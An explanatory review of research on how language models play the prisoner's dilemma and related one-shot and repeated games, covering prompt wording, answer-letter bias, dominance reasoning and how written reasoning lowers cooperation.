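# Defection and dominant-strategy reasoning in language models across game payoffs

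## The prisoner's dilemma and how a language model is made to play it

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff and raises the other player's by more. Each player therefore does better by defecting, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. The name comes from a story in which police question two suspects separately, and each can get a lighter sentence by testifying against the other. Economists, biologists and political scientists have used the game for more than fifty years to study conflicts between private and common interests.

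Since about 2023, researchers have also had large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, play the game. They do this partly because companies now deploy these models as agents that make purchases and negotiate for people, and an agent that defects will get different results for its user than one that cooperates. A model's cooperation rate is the share of its decisions that are the cooperative action, and its defection rate is the rest. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models and found cooperation rates from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent. These rates are hard to interpret without knowing the payoffs, the number of rounds and the exact wording of the prompt.

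### The game in one matrix

Each player receives one of four payoffs: T (temptation) for defecting against a cooperator, R (reward) when both cooperate, P (punishment) when both defect, or S (the sucker's payoff) for cooperating with a defector. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. The examples here use T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, the same payoffs that *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses to benchmark language models. In each cell of the payoff matrix, the first number is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

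| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row player defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player earns 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the column player defects, the row player earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting earns one point more either way, so the row player can choose without guessing what the other will do. But it also takes two points away from the column player. When both players defect, each gains one point from their own choice and loses two from the other's, so each earns 1 instead of the 2 they would have earned if both had cooperated.

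A dominant action pays more than every alternative whatever the other players do. Formally, action a strictly dominates action a′ if u(a, b) > u(a′, b) for every action b open to the other player, where u is the payoff. Action a weakly dominates a′ if it never pays less and pays more against at least one b. Stealing is weakly dominant in the television game show "Split or Steal", which the economist Friederike Mengel discusses in an article for the LSE Business Review. Two contestants who both split share the jackpot, and one who steals from a splitter takes it all. Against a contestant who steals, splitting and stealing both earn nothing, so P equals S and stealing pays more only against a contestant who splits.

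A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. Mutual defection is one, because a player who switches to cooperation lowers their payoff from 1 to 0. It is the game's only equilibrium, as Rossetti and Hilbe (2023) note, because some player gains by defecting in every other outcome. If both players cooperate, either can raise their payoff from 2 to 3, and if only one cooperates, that player can raise theirs from 0 to 1. Comparing the rows once is enough to find the equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma. Other games need iterated elimination, which removes dominated actions, then any that become dominated as a result, and so on.

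### Playing more than once

All of this concerns a one-shot game, which the players play only once, so they can't reward or punish each other in a later round. In a repeated game, the same two players meet for several rounds. *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) describes the length of a repeated game by a stopping probability w, the chance that the game ends after each round. When w = 1, the game is one-shot.

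Repetition changes what pays. Suppose the opponent cooperates first and afterwards copies whatever the player did in the previous round. Over ten rounds of the example matrix, a player who always cooperates earns 20 points. A player who always defects earns 3 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, a total of 12. Defecting still pays more within any single round, but it no longer dominates as a plan for the whole game. (Cooperating nine times and defecting in the tenth round would earn 21, which is where backward induction, working out the last round first and then each earlier one, begins.)

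The copying opponent uses a memory-one strategy, a rule that chooses each move based only on the outcome of the previous round. Four such rules recur in the research on language models. In the table, C stands for cooperate and D for defect, and the player's own previous move comes first.

| Situation | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit-for-tat | Win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | C | D | C | C |
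| After C, C | C | D | C | C |
| After C, D | C | D | D | D |
| After D, C | C | D | C | D |
| After D, D | C | D | D | C |

Tit-for-tat copies the other player's last move. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Economic Games*, it won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised, the second against entrants who already knew of its success. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after a payoff of T or R and changes it after P or S. It therefore keeps exploiting a cooperator, which tit-for-tat does not, and switches to cooperation after both players defect.

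Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects for the rest of the game. This takes more than one round of memory, since the player must know whether the other has ever defected. Pal and colleagues use a shortcut that cooperates only if both players cooperated in the previous round. This works because a player that has begun punishing defected in the previous round, and so keeps defecting. But if a punishing player cooperates by accident in a round when the other player also cooperates, the shortcut makes it return to cooperation, while a player that remembers the whole game keeps punishing. This difference matters for language models because they generate their replies with some randomness.

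### Putting the game into a prompt

An experimenter has to describe the game to a language model in text and find the model's choice in its reply. Affonso builds each prompt from three parts: the rules with the payoffs and the number of rounds, the history of play so far, and a question asking for the next move. The payoffs are written as sentences instead of a table. The following prompt, invented for illustration, has the same parts and adds a goal.

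> You are playing a game with another player. Each of you chooses J or F without seeing the other's choice. If you both choose J, you each get 2 points. If you both choose F, you each get 1 point. If one of you chooses J and the other chooses F, the one who chose J gets 0 points and the one who chose F gets 3. You will play 10 rounds with the same player. In round 1 you chose J and the other player chose F. Try to earn as many points as you can. Do you choose J or F in round 2? Answer with one letter.

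Nearly every sentence in the prompt can change the model's answer. J and F are neutral names for cooperating and defecting. The usual names have moral overtones and would link the question to the large literature on the game in the model's training data. Neutral letters have a smaller problem, which is that a model may favour one letter, or whichever option comes first, regardless of the points. Affonso therefore draws the letters at random from six pairs and shuffles the order of the options separately. The prompt in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) always labels the cooperative choice Option A, so a preference for the letter A would look like cooperation. People may have a similar bias. In one of the experiments with human participants in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and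 colleagues, 2024), most participants seem to have expected the other person to pick whichever option was "A", whatever the payoffs.

Without the sentences about ten rounds and round 1, the prompt would describe a one-shot game. Those sentences add a defection by the other player and later rounds in which the model can respond to it. The description of the opponent also matters, since "another player" could be a person, a different program or a copy of the same model (self-play).

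The sentence stating the model's goal may be the most important part of the prompt. Pal and colleagues' basic prompt says that the final reward is the total number of points but includes no instruction to maximise it. They then tested how adding single sentences changed the play of five models. Adding "Maximize your own number of points" made Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4o defect almost unconditionally, although without it all three had always cooperated after mutual cooperation. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B changed less and still cooperated under some conditions. A defection rate measured with such a sentence in the prompt therefore reflects both the model and the sentence.

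When a prompt asks for only one letter, a model that does not reason before it answers cannot work through the payoffs. Pal and colleagues ask for a single character and no explanation, which makes the choice easy to read. Affonso lets models write at length and uses a program to extract the choice from the reply, which also preserves the stated reasons.

One reply is weak evidence of how a model plays, because the same model can answer the same prompt differently the next time. Pal and colleagues asked each model each question 50 times. Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies varied even though the settings were chosen to make outputs relatively predictable. It cooperated in 41 of 50 opening moves and in 21 of 50 moves after mutual defection. Affonso sampled at temperature 1.0, which makes replies more random, and ran five trials for each pairing of the smaller models. Nine frontier models had only one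 trial per condition, so their individual figures are less precise.

The two experiments also differ in where the history of play comes from. Affonso's models play real games, against each other or against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. Pal and colleagues make up the previous round and ask the model for a response to each of its four possible outcomes, and for an opening move. Their method recovers the strategy itself, while a cooperation rate from real play also depends on the opponent. For example, a model that plays perfect tit-for-tat cooperates in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates, but only in the first round against one that always defects.

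### What a defection rate mixes together

Even in a carefully worded one-shot game, a defection rate of 80 per cent does not show whether the model works out that defecting earns more points whatever the other player does, or whether it defects when it has worked this out. It also does not show whether the model's choice depends only on the points in the prompt.

Whether a model recognizes that defection is dominant needs a separate test, since a model that merely prefers the letter F will also defect when F is the label for defection. Gächter and colleagues required human participants to answer eight questions about each game's payoffs correctly before choosing, and an experimenter can put similar questions to a model. Checking whether the model uses the right terms in its written reasoning is a poor substitute. Affonso reproduces a reply in which GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, concludes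 that "the dominant strategy is to defect" and gives the opponent's repeated defections as its reason. Defection is the dominant move in a single round, but dominance doesn't depend on what the opponent did before, so the model reached that move by a different argument.

A model may also compare both columns correctly and then cooperate. Whether that is an error depends on what the numbers represent. In game theory, a payoff represents everything the player cares about, and Tewolde and colleagues define it that way. Experimenters can only state payoffs in points or money, and Gächter and colleagues say explicitly that their payoffs are material and make no claim about how these relate to the players' wider preferences. Those preferences can change which action is dominant. Suppose a player values each of the other player's points at a fraction α of one of its own. Against a cooperator, cooperating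 is then worth 2 + 2α and defecting is worth 3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 3α and defecting is worth 1 + α. If α exceeds one half, cooperating is worth more in both cases and is therefore the dominant action.

A goal sentence narrows this gap by stating that the player should aim for its own points. The three models that switched to defection under "Maximize your own number of points" were evidently able to find the selfish-looking option, so inability does not explain their earlier cooperation. Their switch is much weaker evidence of dominance reasoning, because Pal and colleagues had described a game of several rounds, where constant defection can be the worse way to collect points, as the totals of 20 and 12 showed. The models may have responded to the competitive tone of the instruction without working out what it required.

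### The human reference point

Experimenters also vary the payoffs in two ways. They can change the payoff scale (λ), a positive number that multiplies every payoff, so λ = 100 turns the example matrix into 300, 200, 100 and 0. They can also change the payoff structure, which is the order of the payoffs and the ratios between their differences. Changing the scale doesn't affect the structure, which is all that should matter to a player who wants only points.

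Affonso puts people's mean cooperation rate in one-shot games at about 37 per cent. The figure comes from the meta-analysis in Mengel's *Risk and Temptation* (2018), which covers 96 studies and more than 3,500 participants. Some of the games it groups as one-shot were played in series, so participants met a new stranger each time but could learn from earlier encounters.

Cooperation rates vary widely around this average. In *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016) ran four one-shot games that differed only in R, and cooperation rose from 23 to 60 per cent as R increased. It is less clear which feature of the payoffs matters most. Mengel found that risk, the loss from cooperating with a defector, best explained the differences among one-shot games. Gächter and colleagues re-analysed those data using only the 36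 games that meet both the usual ordering of payoffs and the condition 2R > T + S, which makes mutual cooperation the best joint outcome. The association with risk was then small and no longer significant, though 36 games is a small sample. In their own experiments, with 1,993 participants, the most robust influence was the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection.

Cooperation rates also depend on who plays. With T = 800, R = 500, P = 400 and S = 180, students at Nottingham cooperated in 28 per cent of decisions, compared with 56 per cent for online workers who played only that game. One-shot rates are the wrong baseline for repeated play. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated in 56.1 per cent of decisions with a fixed partner and 28.5 per cent with changing partners.

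A range of human cooperation rates is a safer baseline than a single figure. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) uses a human range of 20 to 50 per cent across prisoner's dilemma studies. All twelve models in its comparison fall outside that range, and each is either far more cooperative than people or entirely uncooperative. Several models could therefore average 37 per cent even though none of them behaves as people do.

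## Do models find the dominant action in one-shot games?

Recent language models defect almost every time in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma if the prompt tells them to maximise their own points. Tewolde and colleagues found this with models from four companies. The only model that often cooperated was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. But the prisoner's dilemma is an easy test, because you can solve it by comparing the rows of the payoff table once, and textbooks have printed the answer for decades. Recent models also do well in games that take two or three steps to solve, but it is harder to show that they solve them by reasoning about dominance.

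### Defection under an instruction to maximise points

Tewolde and colleagues tested six players: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash twice, once with reasoning on and once with it off. Each met every player, including a copy of itself, three times in each seat, which gives 36 decisions per player in a two-player game. The prompt doesn't name the game, calls the actions A0 and A1, and gives the objective as maximising total points. Models assign each action a probability in whole percentage points, and a program then draws the action, because language models are bad at making random choices.

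Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the experiment includes a three-player public goods game. Each player has one point and can keep it or contribute it to a pool, which grows by half and is then split equally among all three. A player who contributes gets back only half a point from that contribution, whatever the others do, so keeping the point is strictly dominant. If all three contribute, each ends up with 1.5 points, compared with 1 if all three keep theirs.

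The five recent models nearly always defected in both games, usually at a rate of 100 per cent. GPT-4o defected in about half of its decisions in the prisoner's dilemma and about 80 per cent in the public goods game, where defecting meant keeping its point.

The average payoffs confirm this. In this prisoner's dilemma, each act of cooperation costs one player 1 point and gives the other 2, so the average payoff per player equals 1 plus the cooperation rate. The six players averaged 1.097 points, which means they cooperated in 21 of 216 decisions (9.7 per cent). GPT-4o made 36 of the 216 decisions, and if it cooperated in half of them, it would account for 18 of the 21 acts of cooperation. Similar arithmetic puts the contribution rate in the public goods game at 3.4 per cent, about what it would be if GPT-4o contributed a fifth of the time and the other players never did.

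Mixing lowered GPT-4o's average score in the prisoner's dilemma to 0.722 points, below the 1 point that constant defection guarantees. In some replies, Tewolde and colleagues saw GPT-4o identify the dominant action and then randomise anyway to "stay unpredictable", so failure to see that action does not fully explain the mixing. Unpredictability helps in rock-paper-scissors, where an opponent can exploit a pattern, but it has no value in the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating 20 per cent of the time scores 0.2 points less on average than always defecting, whatever the opponent does. The request for probabilities may itself have encouraged GPT-4o to mix.

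The recent models defected even when they were small or answered without reasoning. Qwen3-30B, the cheapest model in the experiment, defected like the others. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning also defected, though it had to give its probabilities with no explanation. The Gemini result complicates the claim that extended reasoning makes models defect, which a later section discusses.

These models were instructed to maximise points, and a similar sentence was enough to make three of Pal and colleagues' models defect. Cooperating is a mistake under such an instruction, and only GPT-4o makes it. The experiment therefore shows that recent models can find the action that serves a stated selfish goal, but not what they would do if the prompt left the goal open.

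*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result with a mostly different set of models. Its main experiment tells each model how similar it is to its opponent. In a baseline condition that omits this information, eight of nine models defected essentially every time: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. The ninth, a version of GPT-4o six months newer than the one in the earlier experiment, again mixed its choices.

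The baseline has only ten samples per model, so a model that defected every time could still have a true cooperation rate as high as 26 per cent, the upper end of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval. Because eight models defected every time, a rate that high is very unlikely for recent models as a group. The two papers share authors, so the second is not a fully independent replication.

### Games that take two or three steps

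In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can ignore the opponent's incentives. The other two games that Tewolde and colleagues use are better tests of strategic reasoning because a player must work out what the opponent will do.

One is a version of the trust game. The first player has already put 1 dollar into the second player's business and decides whether to invest 4 more. The business multiplies the total investment by four. The second player chooses whether to share the returns equally or keep them, without seeing the first player's decision. Each cell lists the first player's payoff first.

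| | Second player shares | Second player keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **First player invests** | 10, 10 | 0, 20 |
| **First player does not invest** | 6, 2 | 4, 4 |

Keeping is strictly dominant for the second player, who gets 20 instead of 10 if the first player invests and 4 instead of 2 otherwise. The first player starts with no dominant action, because investing gives 10 instead of 6 if the second player shares but 0 instead of 4 if the second player keeps. But the second player has no reason to share, and once sharing is ruled out, the first player does better by not investing. Both players then get 4, although investing and sharing would have given them 10 each.

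The published average payoffs show how often models invested. The two players' payoffs add up to 20 if the first player invests, whatever the second player does, and 8 otherwise. The average payoff per player is therefore 4 plus 6 times the share of games with an investment. The actual average was 4.556, so the first player invested in 10 of the 108 games. GPT-4o was the first player in 18 of those games, and investing in half of them would account for nine of the ten investments. The recent models almost always declined to invest, a choice that takes two steps of reasoning to find.

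The traveller's dilemma takes three steps of reasoning to solve. Two sellers each name a price of 2, 3, 4 or 5. If the prices match, both earn that price. If they differ, the seller who named the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. The table shows one seller's payoffs.

| Own price | Other names 2 | Other names 3 | Other names 4 | Other names 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
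| **2** | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **3** | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| **4** | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| **5** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

1. Naming 4 weakly dominates naming 5. The two earn the same against 2 and 3, and 4 earns more against 4 (4 instead of 2) and against 5 (6 instead of 5). Remove 5 for both sellers.
2. Naming 3 now weakly dominates naming 4. It earns the same against 2 and more against 3 (3 instead of 1) and 4 (5 instead of 4). This did not hold before, because 4 earned more than 3 against an opponent who named 5. Remove 4.
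3. Only 2 and 3 remain. Naming 2 earns 2 instead of 0 against 2, and 4 instead of 3 against 3, so the last step is a case of strict dominance.

Both sellers name 2 and earn 2 each, though they would have earned 5 each if both had named 5. The argument assumes that each seller is rational, expects the other to rule out 5, and expects the other to expect the same of them.

Models followed this chain most of the way. The two payoffs always add up to twice the lower price, so the average payoff, 2.185, is also the average lower price. Over 108 games, the lower prices total 20 points above the minimum of 2, so at least one seller named 2 in at least 88 games. GPT-4o alone can't account for all 20 points, because the lower price exceeds 2 only if both sellers name more than 2, and GPT-4o's three games against itself could add at most 9 points. At least one of the recent models therefore sometimes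 named more than 2.

A very cautious model can also name 2 without any chain of reasoning, because 2 guarantees 2 points and every other price can leave the seller with nothing. The trust game has the same weakness, because not investing guarantees 4 points and investing can earn 0. The problem is unavoidable in the prisoner's dilemma, since a strictly dominant action always has the best worst case.

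Games with several steps can separate caution from reasoning if they use different payoffs. Suppose investing earned the first player 10 if the partner shares and 3 if the partner keeps the money, while not investing earned 2 and 4 in the same two cases. A first player who works out that the partner will keep the money should not invest, because 4 is more than 3. A cautious player would invest, because the worst outcome is then 3 instead of 2. None of the four games has this payoff structure.

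Some evidence suggests that caution plays a part. Tewolde and colleagues also ran a stag hunt, in which both players earn most by hunting a stag together, but a player who hunts it alone does badly. Hunting a hare is safer, and neither action is dominant. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly struggled to choose the stag. GPT-5.2's defections in the other games are therefore consistent with either eliminating dominated actions or avoiding risk.

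Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort the models' written reasoning into 15 kinds of justification. In the unmodified games, almost no replies appealed to trust or collective welfare, and the few that did came from Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning. Across the whole benchmark, which adds devices such as contracts to the same games, the most common justifications were the model's own payoff and equilibrium play. These justifications fit dominance reasoning, but a model that has memorized the equilibrium can also write a correct justification for it.

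### Reasoning or a remembered answer

Hiding a game's name only partly prevents recall. A model can recognise the prisoner's dilemma from payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the advice to defect is common in its training data. Tewolde and colleagues note that their models did better in the prisoner's dilemma than in any other game in the benchmark, and suggest that either its simplicity or its frequency in the training data could explain this. Recall is less of a problem in their traveller's dilemma and simultaneous trust game, since by their account nobody had tested AI agents on either game before, although the traveller's dilemma has been in the economics literature since 1994.

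A simple preference for one label is easier to rule out. In the published prompts, A1 is the defecting action in the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game and the trust game, but in the traveller's dilemma the defecting action, a price of 2, is A0. A model that always chose A1 would name a price of 3 in that game.

A stronger test changes the payoffs so that the remembered answer is wrong. Kundu and colleagues varied the payoffs and found that models adapted fairly predictably, but they also gave the models similarity scores, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary dominance reasoning. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (De Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) went further and reversed the dominant action.

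They presented the prisoner's dilemma as an investment game in which two players each choose project green or project blue. Both earn 5 points if they both choose green and 3 if they both choose blue. If they differ, the one who chose blue earns 7 and the other earns 2, so blue is defection. They paired this game with a harmony game, in which cooperating is strictly dominant. Lowering 7 to 4 and 3 to 1, for example, would turn the investment game into a harmony game, because green would then earn more against either choice. A model that defected because defection is the familiar clever answer, without comparing the payoffs, would get the harmony game wrong.

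In the harmony game, cooperating earns more than defecting whatever the other player does. Three older models without extended reasoning (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) cooperated only about 60 per cent of the time, while three newer reasoning models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) cooperated 100 per cent of the time. Every model scored full marks on a comprehension quiz before play, so the older models understood the rules but failed to apply them. In one reply, GPT-4o called it "safer" to defect again because the other player had a competitive reputation and both had defected in the previous round. But defecting would earn it less even if the other player defected again.

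Models played these games for 20 rounds against scripted partners, who varied in reputation, strategy and facial expression. The repetition makes the prisoner's dilemma results hard to compare with those of Tewolde and colleagues, but the harmony game provides a useful contrast. In the prisoner's dilemma, the newer models cooperated in 91.2 per cent of decisions with a generous partner and 17.7 per cent with an exploitative one. In the harmony game, they cooperated every time with both. Their behaviour would not have changed so sharply between games if they had only been copying their partners or following a cooperative habit, so they must have been responding to the payoffs.

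The newer models had only one run for each of the 18 combinations of partner traits, compared with five for the older ones, but a perfect score over 54 runs is unlikely to be due to chance. The cause of the improvement is less clear. The two groups differ in training data, size and safety training as well as in reasoning, and the newer models still did better than the older ones when the experimenters reduced their thinking. De Melo and colleagues call the harmony game an initial diagnostic and ask for harder tests, including some with weakly dominant strategies. The traveller's dilemma is one such test, and the recent models did not play it quite perfectly.

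### Beliefs that do not reach the action

Random payoffs are another way to prevent recall, because the model is unlikely to have seen the same matrix before. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, drew every payoff at random between 0 and 10 and had models play several rounds against an opponent who chose A or B with fixed, hidden probabilities. In the sample prompt, B earns the model 9.6 points if the opponent plays A and 7.9 if the opponent plays B, while A earns 4.2 and 4.4, so B is dominant.

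If the payoffs are independent, about half of all such matrices have a dominant action, because A and B are equally likely to be the better reply to each of the opponent's two actions, and the better reply is the same for both half the time. In the other half, the best choice depends on what the opponent is likely to do, so the model has to form a belief about this and act on it. Sobotka and colleagues measured this belief by asking the model directly and by training a linear probe, a simple statistical model that predicts the opponent's strategy from the language model's internal activations. The probe was usually more accurate than the model's own answer.

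They then compared the model's play with the best response to its decoded belief, meaning the action that earns most if the belief is right. The best response earned more than the model's play in about 95 per cent of games with Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, three models with public weights. That figure overstates the problem because it counts any gain, even the tiny one available when a model puts a little probability on the worse action. The size of the shortfall is more informative. Llama closed only 34.4 per cent of the gap between random choice and the best possible play. Acting on its decoded belief would have closed 96.2 per cent of the remaining gap.

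Sobotka and colleagues call this a belief-action gap, but part of it must be a failure to find dominant actions. If half the games have a dominant action and a loss occurs in 95 per cent of all games, then a loss occurs in at least 90 per cent of the games with a dominant action. The model didn't need a belief about its opponent to choose the best action in those games.

Some of the loss came from models favouring one answer letter over the other. Llama often gave the best response a probability above 0.9 when it was labelled A, but when it was labelled B the probability was much lower and varied widely. Llama still favoured A after the experimenters switched the order of the options, so its bias was towards the letter rather than the first option. GPT-5.4 mini leaned towards B. Writing the model's belief about the opponent into the prompt reduced Llama's bias. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6,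 which reasoned in writing before they answered, mostly had no letter bias. With a bias like Llama's, a measured defection rate would depend heavily on which letter stood for defection.

GPT-5.4 mini is the most useful model for comparison because it is also one of the eight that always defected in the baseline of Kundu and colleagues. In two-action games with random payoffs, another action would have had a higher expected payoff under the model's own stated beliefs in only 8.5 per cent of trials. With a third action, the figure rose to 28.1 per cent. Consistent defection in a two-by-two game therefore doesn't guarantee good play in a slightly larger one.

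The extra action makes the arithmetic longer and dominance rarer. If both players have three actions and the payoffs are independent, the model has a dominant action in only one matrix in nine, compared with one in two when they have two actions each. More of the games then depend on predicting the opponent. The wider gap could come from the longer comparison, the greater need for prediction, or both. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but a test using only three-action games with a dominant action would.

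A model can also play well despite poor inference. In another condition, the opponent was one of two types with different payoffs. To identify the type, a model had to work out the equilibrium for each set of payoffs and see which one matched the opponent's past moves. Sobotka and colleagues compared three conditions, and the probes were worst at finding the opponent's type in this one. Llama still chose the best response 94 per cent of the time, more often than in the easier conditions. It may have responded directly to the opponent's past moves and the payoffs without working out the type. A model that names 2 in the traveller's dilemma could likewise have skipped the elimination steps.

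### What researchers found in 2023 and 2024

Earlier results were more mixed. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues reported that GPT-4 did well in games that reward self-interest, including the prisoner's dilemma. In *Nicer than humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello found that other models of the period were more forgiving than people and slower to retaliate. Both papers studied repeated games, where cooperation can be the profitable choice, so neither shows whether those models could find a dominant action in a single round.

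In the prisoner's dilemma, the three older models that de Melo and colleagues tested cooperated in 43 to 57 per cent of decisions. In the harmony game, where cooperation is the dominant action, they cooperated in about 60 per cent. The three newer models cooperated in 52 to 57 per cent of decisions in the prisoner's dilemma and 100 per cent in the harmony game. Since the older models' cooperation barely depended on the payoffs, at least part of it probably came from not taking the payoffs into account rather than from a preference for cooperating.

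## How written reasoning, memory and training change the choice

Li and Shirado's *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* reports that, in a one-shot public goods game, GPT-4o contributed its points in 96 per cent of trials when it answered directly and in 33 per cent when it first wrote out fifteen steps of reasoning. Keeping the points is the dominant action, so the reasoning may have helped GPT-4o find it. But the prompt never asked GPT-4o to maximise its own points, so the reasoning may also have introduced that goal.

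### The public goods game with four players

The earlier three-player game is one example of a public goods game. In general, each of N players starts with e points and contributes some amount c to a pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by m and divides it equally among all the players, so player i earns:

(e − cᵢ) + m(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / N

Each point a player contributes returns m/N points to that player. If m is less than N, the player gets back less than one point, so contributing nothing is the dominant action. If m is also greater than 1, the group earns the most when every player contributes everything.

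In Li and Shirado's game, four players each have 100 points and must contribute all or none of them. The game doubles each contribution (m = 2) and splits it equally among the four players, so a contributor gets back 50 of the 200 points.

| Other players who contribute | Payoff for contributing | Payoff for keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 250 |

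Keeping the points earns 50 more in every row. But each player earns 200 if all four contribute and only 100 if none do.

### Written reasoning in a single round

Li and Shirado ran 100 trials in each condition. Their prompt gives the payoffs but no goal, and it describes future interaction as uncertain, so a model could reasonably allow for later rounds. In the reasoning conditions, GPT-4o had to list a fixed number of steps before its conclusion, and if it listed the wrong number, the experimenters asked it again. Five or six steps cut contributions by about 60 per cent, and adding more did not reverse the fall.

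In one five-step reply, GPT-4o clarified its objective, worked out the consequences of contributing and of keeping its points, compared them, considered the uncertainty, and made sure that its choice served its self-interest. The comparison could have lowered cooperation by showing that keeping points earns more. The final step could also have lowered it by adding a goal that isn't in the prompt. A single sentence about maximising points made three of Pal and colleagues' models defect, so a goal that a model writes itself could plausibly have a similar effect.

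In a separate condition, the experimenters showed GPT-4o its first answer and asked it to reflect, consider the outcomes and respond again. This cut contributions by 57.7 per cent. The result is weaker evidence about reasoning, because a request to answer again can imply that the first answer was wrong. Nearly all the first answers were to contribute, so a model that changed its answer for that reason would have switched to keeping its points.

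Li and Shirado also compared reasoning models with ordinary models from the same companies. Their prisoner's dilemma multiplies the payoffs in the example matrix by 100. They added a dictator game, in which the model alone decides how many of its 100 points to give a partner. The table shows the number of cooperative choices in 100 trials and the average number of points given away.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game | Points given away |
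|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | 96 | 50 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 16 | 20 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96 | 100 | 47 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 3 | 2 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 | 23 | 49 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 99 | 41 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 96 | 93 | 32 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet provides the cleanest comparison, because the experimenters switched reasoning on and off in the same model. With reasoning on, it cooperated in only four fewer trials out of 100 in the prisoner's dilemma and six fewer in the public goods game. Cooperation fell much more in the OpenAI and Google comparisons, but those were between models with different training, which may account for some of the difference. Not all models without extended reasoning were cooperative, and DeepSeek-V3 defected in 97 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas.

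The cooperative choice is always Option A, so reasoning might also lower cooperation by weakening a preference for that letter. Two further games help test this, because choosing Option A in them means paying to punish someone who has taken points or refused to give any. GPT-4o chose A in only 13 of 100 trials in one of them, so it had no general preference for A. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose A in at least 96 of 100 trials in all four games with lettered options, so its cooperation is harder to interpret. The dictator game has no lettered options, so a letter preference can't explain why all four reasoning versions gave away less in it than their ordinary counterparts.

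When GPT-4o and o1 played the public goods game together for ten rounds, each moved towards the other's behaviour. In groups with two copies of each model, GPT-4o started at about 95 per cent cooperation and o1 at about 20 per cent, and the group ended below 50 per cent. Within a mixed group, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by keeping its points while GPT-4o contributed, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall.

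### A longer game with rewards and punishments

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found a similar difference in a 15-round game among seven copies of the same model. In every round, each copy receives 20 tokens and joins one of two groups. The experimenters multiply each group's contributions by 1.6 and divide the result equally among its members. In one group, members can then spend tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent gives another member one token or takes away three. The prompt again gives no goal.

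A player who expects punishment may do better by contributing, so this is not a pure test of dominance. Cooperation also benefits the group over many rounds, since each player earns 52 tokens per round if everyone contributes fully and 40 if nobody does. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues count a player as a free rider in any round where it contributes five tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Free riders (per cent) |
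|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0 |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 12.6 | 29.5 |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 0 |
| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.3 | 7.2 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 51.4 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 69.3 |

Each of the four ordinary models contributed more than any of the reasoning models. The ordinary models tended to increase or sustain their contributions, whereas o1-mini's eventually fell to zero. At low and medium effort, o3-mini consistently contributed about ten tokens, while o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini switched between contributing and free-riding.

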